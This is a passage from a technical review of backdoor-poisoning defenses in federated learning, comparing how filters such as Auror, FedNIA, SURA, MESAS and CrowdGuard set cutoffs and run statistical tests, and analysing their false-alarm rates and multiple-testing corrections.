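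Two later papers describe the threshold differently. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, says it selects parameters, as Shen and colleagues do. The survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) says the server removes small clusters of clients that exceed a threshold distance. The survey's version would protect honest clients better, since the server could keep a small cluster close to the large one. In the original, α only determines which parameters count, and once some have passed, the server treats the smaller cluster as suspicious however close it is to the larger one.

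Shen and colleagues report that, on handwritten digits and traffic signs, accuracy was nearly unchanged without an attack and fell by at most 3% when 30% of clients were malicious. But α is a fixed threshold that depends on the training data, so Auror must be tuned like any constant threshold, in addition to forcing a split. If honest clients' data differ enough, their parameters will be further apart than α even without an attack. The survey lists Auror as suitable for IID data only. When Kumari and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy was 26.1% and backdoor accuracy was 100%. Auror is also slow, because the server must cluster every parameter separately. Krauß and Dmitrienko measured a runtime of 12 hours, against 24 seconds for their own filter, which splits the clients in two only after a test indicates a possible attack.

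*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) uses the same forced split, but each participant applies it to training examples instead of updates. K-means finds two centres, and the method labels one malicious and the other benign, so on a clean dataset it would label a group of good examples malicious.

### Adding a margin to the mean

A rule can accept everyone if its cutoff is far enough above the average. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, use

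cutoff = mean + λ × standard deviation

and reject clients whose scores exceed it. To get the scores, the server feeds 100 random noise inputs to each client's model and records how strongly the model's internal units respond on average. It also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the responses of the shared model. A client's score is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing that client's responses. The server needs no test data for this.

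BayBFed's cutoff is the special case λ = 0, apart from how it treats ties. The table shows the share of honest clients that each λ rejects in an attack-free round if the scores follow a normal or an exponential distribution. The last column gives the highest possible share under any distribution.

| λ | Normal | Exponential | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36.8% | no useful limit |
| 1 | 15.9% | 13.5% | 50% |
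| 2 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.8% | 10% |

The upper limit comes from Cantelli's inequality, under which at most 1/(1 + λ²) of a distribution can be λ or more standard deviations above its mean. Hallaji and colleagues use the inequality to justify the form of the cutoff. Because the server computes the mean and standard deviation from that round's scores, the limit applies to each round. With 50 clients and λ = 2, the server can reject at most ten, and if the scores are normally distributed, it will reject about one per attack-free round.

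The normal column can be badly wrong at high values of λ because reconstruction errors cannot be negative and may well have a long upper tail. If they were exponential, λ = 3 would reject 14 times as many honest clients as the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution.

Hallaji and colleagues compared λ = 1, 2 and 3 in experiments with 50 clients, up to 20% of them malicious. The cutoff at λ = 1 missed the fewest malicious clients but rejected the most honest ones. Raising λ to 2 considerably reduced the number of honest clients rejected. Raising it to 3 reduced that number further but let many more malicious clients through, so they chose 2. Cantelli's inequality helps explain the misses because it limits correct rejections as well as false ones. At λ = 3, fewer than 10% of clients can exceed the cutoff, even if 20% are malicious.

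The FedNIA paper also reports training models with 100 honest clients and no attack. On handwritten characters, FedNIA was less accurate than plain averaging at first but later matched it. The paper attributes the slow start to the autoencoder, which needs several rounds of training. The final accuracy is consistent with FedNIA rejecting few updates, but it doesn't show how many were rejected.

### Starting from the median

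Malicious scores raise both the mean and the standard deviation, and so they raise the cutoff meant to catch them. In the example with four attackers, the standard deviation is 0.235, so the cutoff at λ = 2 is 0.78 and the server accepts all four malicious clients at 0.60. A median-based rule replaces both quantities with ones that a minority of clients cannot move very far. Let M be the median score, and let MAD, the median absolute deviation, be the median of the distances |sᵢ − M|. The standardised score is

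zᵢ = (sᵢ − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

For normally distributed scores, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations above the centre.

Kim and colleagues use this formula in their filter, SURA. The server takes each client's model, trains it for 12 steps to do worse on ten clean images, and records how much its error grows. It then computes z and rejects clients with z above 2.03. Kim and colleagues chose 2.03 because 98% of honest scores stayed below it when they ran the system without attackers. The cutoff therefore combines this constant with a centre and a spread that the server recalculates each round.

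The calibration held up well on the task it was made for. SURA rejected 1.65% of honest clients, close to the intended 2%, and 95.2% of malicious ones. With the same constant and other sets of ten images, the false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 2.1%. These figures are all from rounds with four attackers, whose high scores raise the median and MAD slightly, so the false-positive rate without attackers may be a little higher. At a 2% rate, a server with 20 honest clients would reject about 40 of their updates in 100 rounds, while a rule that rejects half would reject about 1,000.

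Here is how the cutoffs perform in the two example rounds. The ranking rule uses m = 4, the correct number for the round with an attack.

| Rule | Attack: honest rejected (of 6) | Attack: malicious accepted (of 4) | No attack: honest rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores below the mean | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Remove the top four | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drop the smaller of two clusters | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
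| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Median rule, z above 2.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores suit the median rule unusually well because the honest ones are close together and the malicious ones are far away. Real scores overlap more, and several details of the formula then matter.

*TinyGuard* (2026) leaves out the factor of 1.4826 and sets its cutoff at the median plus λ times the plain MAD, with λ between 2 and 3, so it never rejects clients with scores below the median. For normal scores, this cutoff is only 1.35 to 2.02 standard deviations above the centre, and the rule would reject 8.9% of honest clients at λ = 2 and 2.2% at λ = 3. An operator who read λ = 2 as two standard deviations would expect to reject 2.3% of honest clients but would reject almost four times as many.

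The MAD can also be too small. If more than half the clients have the same score, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so SURA uses the ordinary standard deviation instead. A MAD just above zero is more harmful because it causes no visible error. Suppose five honest clients score 0.119, 0.120, 0.121, 0.125 and 0.130. The median is 0.121 and the MAD is 0.002, which gives the last client a z of 3.0. SURA's cutoff would reject that client, although its score is only 7% above the median.

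*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this by setting a minimum spread equal to a fraction ρ of the median score. If ρ were 0.1, the spread in the example would be 0.0121 instead of 0.003, and the last client's z would fall to 0.7. The minimum is meant for systems with few clients, where a tiny MAD is more likely. It also keeps any client from losing much weight when all scores are within a few percent of one another. However, it requires choosing another constant, ρ.

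Some filters set a fixed threshold for a client's distance from the median. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), the server computes two such distances for each client and rejects the client if either one reaches its fixed threshold. An honest client can fail either test, so if each threshold alone rejected 2% of honest clients, the two together could reject up to 4%.

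*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) also uses a median. It scores each client's update by how much the update changes the shared model's accuracy on a common set of test examples. The method compares each change with the round's median change instead of rejecting every update that lowers accuracy, because an honest client with unusual data can lower accuracy when the server tries that client's update alone. The comparison gives a trust score that is 0.5 for a client at the median.

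That comparison works only while the median client is honest. In the paper's experiments, 20% of all clients were malicious, but the share among those selected could vary from round to round. If attackers are the majority in a round, the median score lies among their scores or next to them, and honest clients may become the outliers.

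## Testing a round for signs of an attack before removing anyone

MESAS, Krauß and Dmitrienko's filter, splits the clients into two groups only after a statistical test detects an anomaly in the round's scores.

A round goes as follows.

1. The server computes six scores for every client, for the whole model and again for each layer.
2. For each score, it finds the median and checks whether the clients above it lie about as far away as the clients below it. It also looks for single extreme scores.
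3. If a check raises an alarm, the server sorts the clients into two clusters by that score and marks everyone in the smaller cluster.
4. After going through all the scores, it removes the marked clients and repeats steps 2 and 3 with the rest.
5. Once no check raises an alarm, it averages the updates of the clients that remain.

### Six scores for each update

The scores are calculated from the shared model G, the client's update U and the client's finished model, L = G + U. The last column of the table shows the scores for a toy model with four parameters, where G = (1, 2, −1, 0.5) and U = (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.4).

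| Score | Formula | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| EUCL | ‖U‖ | 0.46 |
| COS | 1 − (L · G) / (‖L‖ ‖G‖) | 0.015 |
| COUNT | number of entries of U above zero | 2 |
| VAR | variance of the entries of L | 1.15 |
| MIN | smallest non-zero entry of U, ignoring signs | 0.1 |
| MAX | largest entry of U, ignoring signs | 0.4 |

The paper's printed formula for COS contains only one vector, U, but a cosine needs two. The version above follows the paper's text, where COS measures the angle between L and G.

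COS compares two whole models, so it rises when a longer update turns L further from G. If the client in the toy example multiplies U by five, COS rises from 0.015 to 0.21. An attacker who scales an update to outweigh the others therefore changes both EUCL and COS. The same scaling would not change the cosine in FLTrust, which compares the directions of two updates.

Two models can also lie at the same angle from G while differing from it in opposite directions. COUNT can distinguish them because it measures how many parameters increased. A normal COUNT is also hard for an attacker to fake. An attacker can train a model to have a normal EUCL by adding a term to the training objective. A similar term for COUNT would not guide training, because a slight change in a parameter almost never changes COUNT, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

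VAR measures how widely the model's parameters are spread. A few extreme values barely affect a variance taken over millions of parameters, so MIN and MAX are meant to catch them. Krauß and Dmitrienko believe that no earlier defense used COUNT, VAR, MIN or MAX.

The server scores each layer separately because a backdoor may be in one layer and hardly affect the totals for the whole model. This also stops an attacker from hiding by replacing one suspicious layer with a copy from an honestly trained model, since the backdoor must then be in another layer, which the server also scores.

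### Comparing the two sides of the median

If most clients are honest, the median lies within the range of honest scores. MESAS assumes that honest scores spread evenly on both sides of the median. The server lists the distances from the median to the scores below it and, separately, to the scores above it. It then runs three tests, each with the null hypothesis that the two lists come from the same distribution.

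The t-test compares the average distances:

t = (mean above − mean below) / √(s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clients in the two lists, and s² is the pooled variance within the lists. A large positive or negative t gives a small p-value. A group of attackers on one side of the median usually makes the average distance on that side much larger.

Two lists of distances can have the same average but differ in spread, for example if one contains only values near 0.05 and the other contains a mixture of 0.01 and 0.09. Levene's test measures each distance's absolute deviation from the centre of its own list, then compares the average deviations of the two lists.

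The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the lists as a whole. For every distance x, it computes the fraction of each list that is at most x. Its statistic D is the largest difference between the two fractions. D is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if every distance in one list is smaller than every distance in the other.

One extreme score may have little effect on any of these tests, so the server also raises an alarm if any of the original scores is more than three standard deviations from the round's mean (the 3σ rule).

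All three tests check whether the scores are symmetric around the median, which is not quite the same as checking for an attack, because honest scores can also be asymmetric. MIN, for instance, is the smallest of a very large number of positive values, and such minimums often follow a roughly exponential distribution, with a long upper tail. If the honest scores were exponential with a mean of 1, scores below the median would be 0.39 from it on average, and scores above the median would be 1.0 from it.

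Whether this triggers an alarm depends on the number of clients. With 20 honest clients and those typical distances, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07, far above the significance level of 0.0001 that MESAS uses for IID data. With 100 honest clients, the same distances give a p-value of about 0.00005, so the server raises an alarm although nobody is attacking. Adding clients makes the test more sensitive to both attacks and harmless asymmetry.

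### From an alarm to a removal

An alarm shows that something is wrong with a list of scores but not which clients are responsible. MESAS finds them by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every client in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until two are left. The server marks the smaller group as malicious because it assumes most clients are honest.

This is a forced split like the ones in the previous section. The tests make such splits less frequent, but a split after a false alarm does the same damage.

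The server runs the tests and the clustering on each score separately, and one mark is enough to remove a client. It can therefore remove different kinds of attackers in one round, even if one group stands out only in MAX and another only in COS. Repeating the procedure helps when very extreme attackers conceal milder ones. The first pass may put the extreme attackers in one cluster and everyone else in the other, but once the extreme attackers are removed, the milder ones become the outliers.

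### Three example rounds

The examples use 20 clients, one score per client and a significance level of 0.0001. In the first round, the 11 honest clients have scores from 0.95 to 1.05 and the nine malicious clients have scores from 1.26 to 1.34, both in steps of 0.01.

The two middle scores are 1.04 and 1.05, so the median is 1.045. Ten honest clients score below the median, at distances from 0.005 to 0.095, with an average of 0.05. The remaining honest client scores above it at a distance of 0.005, and the nine attackers score above it at distances from 0.215 to 0.295. The average distance for these ten clients is 0.23.

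The pooled variance is 0.0039, so t = 0.18 / 0.028 = 6.4, and the p-value is about five in a million. That is well below the significance level, so the server raises an alarm.

None of the other checks would have detected the attack. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, all the distances below the median are at most 0.095, but only one in ten of those above it is, so D is 0.9. The exact p-value is 0.0002, just too high to signal an attack. Levene's test, with deviations taken from each list's median, gives a p-value of 0.40. The 3σ rule flags no one because nine attackers out of 20 raise the standard deviation to 0.15, so their highest score is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

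After the alarm, the clustering puts the 11 honest clients in one group and the nine attackers in the other, and the server removes the attackers. It then repeats the procedure with the honest clients. The new median is 1.00, with five clients on each side at distances of 0.01 to 0.05. The lists are identical, so every p-value is 1 and the server accepts all 11 clients.

In the second round, all 20 clients are honest and score from 0.91 to 1.10 in steps of 0.01. The lists on either side of the median, 1.005, are again identical, so the server removes nobody. A rule that accepted only scores below the average would have rejected ten of these clients.

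The third round has 19 honest clients, scoring from 0.91 to 1.09, and one attacker at 1.30.

| | Nine attackers | No attackers | One attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test, p-value | 0.000005 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Levene's test, p-value | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, p-value | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 |
| Most extreme score, in standard deviations from the mean | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Clients removed | the nine attackers | none | the one attacker |

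The t-test and the 3σ rule each detect attacks that the other misses. A lone attacker barely changes the average distance, so only the 3σ rule detects it. But the 3σ rule is useless against a large group of similar attackers, because in a round of 20 clients, at most one can score more than three standard deviations above the mean.

With 20 clients, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot reach significance at this level in the first pass, whatever the scores are. The median of an even number of scores lies midway between the two middle ones, so the list of distances above the median and the list of distances below it start with the same smallest value. D therefore cannot exceed 0.9, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.0002.

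These rounds are tidier than real ones, since the honest scores are perfectly even. The tests also only narrowly detect the attack in the first round. If the nine attackers scored 0.1 lower, from 1.16 to 1.24, they would all still be well above every honest client, but the t-test's p-value would be 0.0002, no check would raise an alarm, and the server would accept all nine. A rule that split every round into two groups would have removed them. MESAS would need another score or layer to reveal the attack.

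### CrowdGuard's version, run by the clients

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) applies almost the same tests to a very different score. A server without its own data can inspect a model's parameters but cannot easily see how the model behaves on real examples. CrowdGuard's server therefore sends all the models to the clients, who run them on their own data and vote on which to reject. Each client runs the models in a secure enclave, a sealed area of the processor whose contents the client cannot read, to keep participants from extracting other people's data from the models.

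The method assumes that a backdoor changes the outputs of some hidden layers, the layers between a network's input and its final output, even on ordinary photographs that the model still labels correctly. A client therefore does not need examples of the attacker's trigger.

For each example and layer, client j measures the distance dᵢ between the layer's output in model i and its output in the shared model. It divides this by dⱼ, the same distance for its own model, which it assumes to be honest, and exaggerates the result:

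rᵢ = dᵢ / dⱼ

hᵢ = (rᵢ − 1)², with a minus sign if rᵢ is below 1

If a model's distance is 10% larger than the client's own, h is 0.01, and if it is twice as large, h is 1. Squaring shrinks small differences relative to large ones.

The client averages h over all examples with the same label, for every label and layer. Principal component analysis then reduces these averages to one score per model, the weighted sum that varies most between models. Rieger and colleagues report that this score always accounted for over 65% of the variation between models, and usually over 80%. The client does this once with Euclidean distances and once with cosine distances.

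The client then runs a t-test, a test for equal variances and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, each at a significance level of 0.01. The paper calls the variance test an F-test, but a footnote identifies it as Levene's test. To find outliers, the client uses the 3σ rule and boxplot limits, which conventionally lie 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. Boxplot limits can catch a single outlier that the 3σ rule misses, because one extreme score inflates the standard deviation but hardly moves the quartiles.

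If a test raises an alarm, the client splits the models into two clusters, as in MESAS, and repeats the procedure on the remaining models. Rieger and colleagues considered splitting the models at the median instead, but that would always flag half of them as malicious, however few actually were.

They also added an emergency stop because the loop had rejected obviously honest models in a few experiments. With 20 models, a client stops after marking more than nine, the largest number of attackers the majority assumption allows. In the printed algorithm, the count restarts for the second type of distance, so a client could still vote against more than nine models in total. The description of MESAS includes no such stop, and one of its experiments seems to have ended with only two of the 11 honest clients left.

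Anyone implementing CrowdGuard should also check how the code divides the scores. According to the text, the client splits them at the median, but the printed algorithm splits them at zero, which is the mean of principal component scores.

Malicious clients vote too, and they can influence their own enclave's vote by feeding it false data. The server first sorts the lists of votes into two clusters and discards the smaller one. From the larger cluster, it then adopts the exact list that the most clients submitted. When all nine malicious clients voted to accept every model and two honest clients each overlooked one attacker, this two-stage method caught 100% of the malicious models, while a plain majority vote on each model caught 78%.

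### The fixed numbers inside a test

A p-value does not depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in the first example round were ten times as large, the distances and their spread would both grow tenfold, and t would still be 6.4. An operator therefore doesn't have to change the significance level when honest updates shrink during training. Cutoffs computed from each round's scores have the same advantage.

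CrowdGuard and MESAS still use preset constants. CrowdGuard has a significance level of 0.01, a 3σ limit, a boxplot limit, a maximum number of removals and a fixed number of clusters, two, although Rieger and colleagues say that it relies purely on probabilistic thresholds and has no empirically chosen limits that depend on the dataset. MESAS also has a 3σ limit and always uses two clusters, and its developers set its significance level differently for different kinds of data.

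The choice of significance level can decide whether the server removes the attackers. In the variant of the first round with attackers between 1.16 and 1.24, the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both give a p-value of 0.0002. At CrowdGuard's level of 0.01, both tests would raise an alarm and the server would remove all nine attackers, but at 0.0001 neither test would raise an alarm and the server would keep them.

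Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01 makes alarms rarer, so the filter rejects fewer honest models and misses more malicious ones. The CrowdGuard paper's discussion of the parameters suggests instead that a lower setting makes the filter more sensitive and causes it to reject more honest models.

A filter can avoid the forced removal without a statistical test. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter, GeminiGuard, which chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette coefficient, a measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. The coefficient isn't defined for a single cluster, so this step always finds at least two, even among honest clients. GeminiGuard then removes only updates that lie further than a threshold τ from the centre of every cluster, rather than discarding the smaller cluster, so an attack-free round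 can pass intact. The drawback is that the operator must choose τ, a distance, on the scale of the scores.

### How MESAS performed

In the main comparison, Krauß and Dmitrienko trained an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds without attacks and then tested each defense on one attacked round. There were 20 clients with IID data. Nine of them altered a tenth of their images by adding a small square to the corner and changing the label.

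| Defense | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.94% | 63.81% |
| MESAS | 1.85% | 63.57% |
| FoolsGold | 1.85% | 63.57% |
| FLTrust | 23.08% | 63.49% |
| Clipping | 42.81% | 63.80% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.13% | 63.51% |
| Simple clustering | 74.62% | 65.06% |
| FLAME | 79.17% | 60.96% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05% | 64.18% |
| Krum | 83.53% | 59.75% |

Averaging only the 11 honest updates gave the same 1.85% and 63.57% as MESAS, so MESAS did as well as a server that knew who the attackers were. It removed essentially all of the attack's effect, since the shared model's backdoor accuracy was already 1.90% before the attacked round. The model presumably gave the attackers' answer by mistake some of the time.

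Four of the defenses were much worse than no defense. A filter that rejects honest updates and accepts malicious ones gives the attackers a larger share of the average. Simple clustering, which apparently kept only two honest clients along with the nine malicious ones, raised the attackers' share from 45% to 82%.

Even without a defense, the attack fell short of the paper's threshold for a successful backdoor, which is accuracy above 60%. When the attackers poisoned 30% of their photographs instead of 10%, backdoor accuracy reached 61.96% without a defense and 1.95% with MESAS. Main-task accuracy with MESAS was 63.36%, slightly below the 63.57% from averaging all the honest updates.

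MESAS also kept backdoor accuracy to at most 3.71% against five other kinds of backdoor, including one triggered by cars in front of striped backgrounds. However, some of these attacks had little effect even without a defense. In a longer experiment, Krauß and Dmitrienko trained a model from scratch for 100 rounds with each defense active throughout. MESAS kept both main-task and backdoor accuracy close to those of a run without an attack.

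CrowdGuard's main experiment also used CIFAR-10 and nine malicious clients out of 20, but with strongly non-IID data and a model that had trained for 1,000 rounds. Backdoor accuracy was 80% without a defense and 0% with CrowdGuard, which classified every client correctly. Main-task accuracy with CrowdGuard was 62.0%, the same as without an attack. In a separate run that began with an untrained model, CrowdGuard accepted every client in the first round, but the malicious updates had no lasting effect, and it caught all the attackers from the next round on.

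### Do the tests or the scores deserve the credit?

FoolsGold uses no statistical test, but it matched MESAS in the main comparison. It compares the directions of clients' last-layer updates and gives little weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, because cooperating attackers tend to send similar updates. A good enough score can therefore stop this attack without a test.

Another experiment shows how much the choice of scores matters. The attackers poisoned 30% of their photographs but copied the last layer from an honestly trained model. FoolsGold did not detect the attack, and backdoor accuracy rose to 63.54%, the same as without a defense. With MESAS, it stayed at 1.95%. This is probably because MESAS examines every layer while FoolsGold examines only one. Examining every layer would help under any decision rule.

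Krauß and Dmitrienko also report that different scores exposed different attacks. MAX exposed the backdoor with the striped backgrounds, while COS and EUCL exposed one whose photographs all had correct labels. When attackers made COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX look normal, their updates stood out in VAR and COUNT. A filter with only one or two of these scores would have missed some of the attacks, however good its tests were.

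In the example round with nine attackers, splitting the clients into two clusters without testing first would have removed the same nine. The tests made a difference only on the second pass, when they kept the server from splitting the 11 honest clients as well. In the round with no attackers, they prevented any removal. These examples suggest that the tests help mainly in attack-free rounds and in the last pass of attacked ones, whereas the main comparison measures how well each defense removes a backdoor.

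Neither paper reports an experiment that separates the two contributions. The simple clustering defense in the MESAS comparison has no test, but it also uses a different clustering algorithm and scores updates by the angles between them. CrowdGuard's comparison includes Auror, which forces a split without a test, but Auror clusters the parameters and does not use hidden-layer outputs.

Rieger and colleagues call the tests the core of CrowdGuard and credit them with its good results. Their experiments on its components replaced the method for combining votes and, separately, the relative distances, but always kept the tests, so they do not show how much the tests contribute. Comparing MESAS with CrowdGuard would not show this either, because the two defenses apply nearly identical tests to different scores. Lyu and colleagues classify the defenses by this difference, placing MESAS under model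 weights and CrowdGuard under hidden layers.

The missing experiment would take little computing time. In CrowdGuard, the tests and clustering together took about 0.1 of the 29.5 seconds that a client needed to check 20 models, and running the models took most of the rest. A researcher could save the scores from one set of attacked and attack-free rounds and apply several rules to them: MESAS's tests, the same clustering without the tests, and a cutoff based on the median.

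## What a significance level guarantees when many tests are run

A significance level of 0.01 limits the false-alarm rate to 1% for a single test whose assumptions hold. MESAS and CrowdGuard run many tests in every round, on scores that may not meet those assumptions, so their false-alarm rates can be far from the significance levels they use.

### Honest scores can be lopsided

MESAS and CrowdGuard test for asymmetry around the median, and a few honest clients with unusual data can cause it.

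Suppose all 20 clients in a round are honest. Fourteen have ordinary data and score from 0.93 to 1.06 in steps of 0.01. The other six have a kind of data that the rest lack, and they score from 1.50 to 1.55. The median is 1.025. Scores below the median differ from it by 0.05 on average, and scores above it differ by 0.308, which gives t = 3.3 and a p-value of 0.004.

This result would raise an alarm at CrowdGuard's significance level of 0.01, and also at the 0.03 that MESAS uses when data differ freely between clients. The clustering step would then remove the six unusual clients, giving a false-positive rate of 30%.

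### The median is only an estimate

Even perfectly symmetric scores can produce too many alarms. When the two lists are equally long, the difference that the t-test examines reduces to

mean above − mean below = 2 × (mean of all scores − median of all scores)

The test therefore checks whether the round's mean and median agree. The server estimates the median from the same scores, but the test's formula accounts for the random spread of the distances and not for error in that estimate. Any such error lengthens all the distances on one side of the median and shortens all those on the other.

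For normally distributed scores in a large round, the true variance of the difference is about 1.57 (π/2) times the variance used in the formula. A t-test at a level of 0.01 then has a false alarm rate of about 0.04. At a level of 0.0001, the rate is about 0.0019, or 19 times the stated level. The excess is smaller in a round of 20 clients.

The tests also assume that clients' scores are independent, but two hospitals that share patients will tend to send similar updates. In the extreme case, where clients come in pairs with identical scores, a round of 100 clients contains only 50 independent scores. This makes t about 1.4 times too large, which by itself raises the false-alarm rate of a large round from 1% to about 7%. In CrowdGuard, the scores also depend on each other because principal component analysis calculates each model's score from all the models together.

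### 378 tests in one round

With six scores for the whole model and for each layer, a network with 20 layers gives MESAS 6 × 21 = 126 lists of scores, and three tests on each list make 378 tests. If K tests are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of exactly α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^K

The tests in MESAS are not independent. For example, a client with a long update in one layer often has a long update overall. The table's figures for independent tests are therefore only an illustration. The union bound holds even when the tests are correlated, so the chance of at least one false alarm is still at most K × α.

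| Level in MESAS | Chance of a false alarm per round, if independent | Union bound | Average number of false alarms in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (IID data) | 4% | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.001 (similar imbalance across clients) | 31% | 38% | 38 |
| 0.03 (data differ freely) | nearly 100% | no useful limit | 1,134 |

(The 4% is 3.7% before rounding, so it is within the bound.) The last column counts first-pass alarms from single tests and does not depend on the correlations either. Correlation only concentrates the alarms in fewer rounds, so 38 of them might fall in ten rounds instead of 30. If all 378 tests always agreed, the chance of a false alarm per round would be α. At a level of 0.001, the true chance is therefore between 0.1% and 38%, provided that each test's false-alarm rate matches its level.

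The pruning loop adds tests only after an alarm, so in an attack-free round the first pass decides whether the server removes anyone. In an attacked round, the server runs another 378 tests on the honest clients after removing the attackers, which creates another chance of rejecting honest updates.

The significance level does not apply to the 3σ rule, so lowering it would not reduce that rule's false alarms. In a round of 20 clients with normally distributed scores, a client will be more than three standard deviations from the mean about 1% of the time, which is a hundred times the significance level of 0.0001. Over 126 independent lists, the rule alone would raise an alarm in about 72% of attack-free rounds. The real figure is probably lower because the lists are correlated.

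These figures assume normally distributed scores, as does *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023), which describes a filter with a cutoff at the mean plus λ standard deviations. The paper bounds the probability of flagging an honest client by

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

At λ = 3 this is 0.15%. The paper justifies the assumption by the central limit theorem, but the bound would not hold for long-tailed scores, which would also make FedNIA's cutoff unreliable.

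CrowdGuard runs far fewer tests. Each client applies three tests to each of two lists of scores, six tests in all, so the union bound on its chance of a false alarm in the first pass is 6%, excluding the outlier checks. Twenty clients run 120 tests per round, but one client's false alarm rarely matters because the server combines the votes. Voting protects less than it would if the clients' errors were independent, because all the clients examine the same models and an odd but honest model may look odd to many of them.

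### A lower level makes a test less sensitive

Rieger and colleagues write in a footnote that they chose a significance level of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05 partly to make CrowdGuard more sensitive, but a lower level makes it less sensitive.

If an attack shifts the difference between the two average distances by three standard errors, a t-test in a large round detects it 85% of the time at a significance level of 0.05, 66% at 0.01, and 19% at 0.0001.

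### Small rounds cannot produce small p-values

In a round with few clients, a test at a strict significance level may be unable to detect any attack. Suppose there are 11 clients and the server leaves out the median client, with five clients on each side of it. The ten remaining distances can be divided into two lists of five in 252 ways, all equally likely if the null hypothesis holds. The most extreme result, in which every distance in one list is smaller than every distance in the other, occurs in two of them. An exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, so it cannot detect any attack at a level of 0.001.

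The smallest possible p-value is higher with 10 clients than with 11, because an even number of clients rules out complete separation, as in the 20-client examples. With 10 clients it is 20/252, or 0.079, which is above every significance level that MESAS or CrowdGuard uses. A round with an even number of clients needs at least 22 for the test to reach 0.0001 on the first pass.

The t-test has no such minimum because its p-value comes from a formula. With five distances on each side, the p-value can be 0.00001, but a value that small depends on the assumption that the distances are normally distributed, and ten distances are too few to confirm that.

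### Bonferroni: a stricter level for every test

The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests:

level for each test = α / K

With four tests and α = 0.05, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6, only the first raises an alarm.

For 378 tests and α = 0.05, the Bonferroni level is 0.00013. MESAS's level for IID data, 0.0001, is slightly stricter, so it works as a Bonferroni correction for one round, although Krauß and Dmitrienko do not present it as one. Their other two levels are much too high to do the same. To limit the chance of any false alarm over 100 rounds to 5%, the operator would need a level of about one in a million.

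The Bonferroni correction follows from the union bound, so it holds even when the tests are correlated. The server knows the number of tests, but the correction also needs p-values that are accurate when very small, and the server does not have these. The relative error grows as the significance level falls. For example, the t-test with an estimated median gives four times too many false alarms at 0.01 and 19 times too many at 0.0001.

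### Permutation: letting the round supply its own comparison

A permutation test gets the p-value by counting instead of from the formula. The server rearranges the data in ways that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. The 2/252 above is a permutation p-value.

The same idea can turn all 378 tests into one. The server records how far each client is from the median on each of the 126 lists. It then flips a coin for every client and, on tails, reverses the signs of all that client's deviations together, which preserves the correlations between scores and layers. It recalculates the medians, repeats the 378 tests and notes the smallest p-value. After B sets of coin flips,

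p = (1 + number of sets whose smallest p-value is at most the real one) / (B + 1)

If B = 999 and four sets are at least as extreme as the real round, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The operator can compare this single p-value with a level of 0.01, without a Bonferroni correction for the 378 tests.

The server has everything it needs for a sign-flipping test except a guarantee that honest scores are symmetric. Flipping signs leaves the distribution of honest scores unchanged only if that distribution is symmetric, so the 14 ordinary and six unusual clients would still look like an attack. Estimating the median also makes the p-value approximate instead of exact.

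### Benjamini–Hochberg: limiting the honest share of removals

Bonferroni guards against even one false alarm, which is strict if the server is about to remove nine clients. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of removed clients that are honest. (When the server removes nobody, the share counts as zero.) The server sorts the n clients' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

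p(k) ≤ k × α / n

and removes the k clients with the smallest p-values.

Suppose there are 20 clients, α is 0.05, and the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.2. The limits for the first five are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. The fourth p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the server removes four clients. Bonferroni would remove only the first.

Limiting the false discovery rate also limits false alarms, although it differs from the false-positive rate. In an attack-free round, every client the server removes is honest, so any removal makes the share of false removals 100%. Keeping the false discovery rate at or below 5% therefore means that the server removes anyone in at most 5% of attack-free rounds, which is useful for a filter that runs all the time. The rate is still an average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in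 Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses, and the share of false removals in any one round can be much higher.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a valid p-value for each client. MESAS computes p-values only for lists of scores, and a later clustering step chooses which clients to remove. Applying the procedure to the 378 p-values would limit the share of alarms that are false, but not how many honest clients the clustering removes.

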